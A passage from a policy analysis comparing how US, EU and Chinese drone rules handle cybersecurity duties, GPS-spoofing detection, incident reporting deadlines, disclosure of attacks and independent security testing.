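In the United States, the FAA's proposed rule would require manufacturers to protect drones from "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction". Crowell & Moring points out that this term excludes jamming, although the FAA's fact sheet describes the duty more broadly, as protection from "intentional electronic interference". It is unclear whether the term covers false satellite signals, which corrupt the information an aircraft uses but don't break into a network. The FAA could settle this with one sentence in the final rule.

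A traffic service provider normally compares a drone's approved route with the position the drone reports. This misses a drone that has left its route because its navigation signal was spoofed, since the drone still reports that it is on course. China's national platform has the same weakness. Both would need an independent source of position, such as ground radar, and none of the three regulatory systems clearly requires one. Detection is therefore the weakest duty in all three systems, and the easiest to test.

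**Reporting.** In the United States, an operator under the ordinary small-drone rules would not have to report this landing, because those rules require a report only after a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. The proposal would also require reports of unplanned landings. If the event also counted as a security breach that caused a loss of control, the operator would have to report it within 96 hours of the event, even if it discovered the breach later. An operator that reviews its flight logs once a week might discover the attack seven days after it happened, when the report would already be three days late. The European deadline is more sensible because it runs from when the operator learns of the event.

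European operators normally have 72 hours to report, but if a drone needs neither a certificate nor a declaration, EU law requires a report only when someone is killed or seriously hurt or a crewed aircraft is involved. The harmless landing in the car park might therefore go unreported. In China, the operator would report to the CAAC. Since November 2025, companies there must also report larger cyber incidents to the internet regulator, in most cases within four hours, though this incident, which involves only one drone, would probably be too small to count.

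In the EU, the operator must analyse any reportable event and normally has three months to send the authority its final results. The report also goes into a shared European database, which is mostly closed to the public. Under the American proposal, the manufacturer would have to issue safety bulletins and tell the FAA within ten days of identifying a hazard in one of its models. But the proposal doesn't define "hazard", so a manufacturer could decide that a false signal was someone else's crime rather than a fault in its drone. Chinese rules on software flaws require manufacturers to tell the industry ministry within two days and generally forbid researchers to publish details before a fix is available.

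If the drone had never noticed the false signal and had flown home safely, none of the systems would have recorded anything.

### Cost, delay and public evidence

Companies have some fair complaints about the American proposal. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that drone associations want a simple way for companies with waivers and good safety records to move to the new system. Operators also object that flight coordinators would give only high-level commands through automated systems and could not fly the drone by hand. For security, a short list of commands gives an intruder less to misuse, but a coordinator who sees from the video that the drone is in the wrong place would have fewer ways to correct its position.

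The US Chamber of Commerce calls the reporting duty "overly broad" (Beard, 2025, *U.S. Chamber calls on FAA to harmonize cyber reporting requirements*). As written, the rule would cover unauthorised access to any of an operator's networks, even if it had no effect on flights, so a stolen payroll password would count. The Chamber wants to limit reports to incidents that affect safe operation, but a company often can't tell at first whether an intruder in the office network has reached the fleet software. A better compromise would be to require a short notice for every intrusion, and a full report only if the intruder could have reached systems that affect flights.

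The delay also weakens security, because drones already flying under waivers have no general cybersecurity duty while the final rule is under review. The FAA could have issued the security requirements separately while it continued to argue about right of way.

Opponents of public reporting argue that companies share more when they know their reports will stay private. In August 2025, the FAA proposed protecting information that companies share through two national safety programmes from disclosure. The National Air Transportation Association (NATA), which represents aviation businesses, supports the idea in *FAA Seeks Comments on Proposed Order to Protect Safety-Critical Information* (2025). Confidential reporting has worked well in aviation for decades, particularly for human mistakes.

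An attack that works on one company's drones may also work on its competitors' drones. Much of what is known about the Amazon crashes and the false alerts in Washington comes from public investigation records and open radio data. Regulators could publish a short description of each attack once a repair is available, without naming employees or revealing exact detection thresholds. They could also publish the number of incidents per flight hour, which researchers can't calculate now because they lack the total flight hours.

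Outside testing deserves at least as much attention, because all three regulatory systems rely heavily on policies, declarations or evidence that only the regulator sees. In Unifly's test for the FAA, hardening closed many gaps in the product's protections but left nearly as many vulnerabilities as before. A policy review would have recorded mainly the improved protections.

Testing every small operator would be expensive, but many operators use the same drones and traffic services. If 50 companies share one provider, one independent test of that provider covers all of them. Regulators could begin with those shared systems and with any aircraft that carries passengers. CSIS doubts whether the FAA has enough inspectors to oversee a much larger industry, which is another reason to use accredited outside testers and make the companies pay for them.
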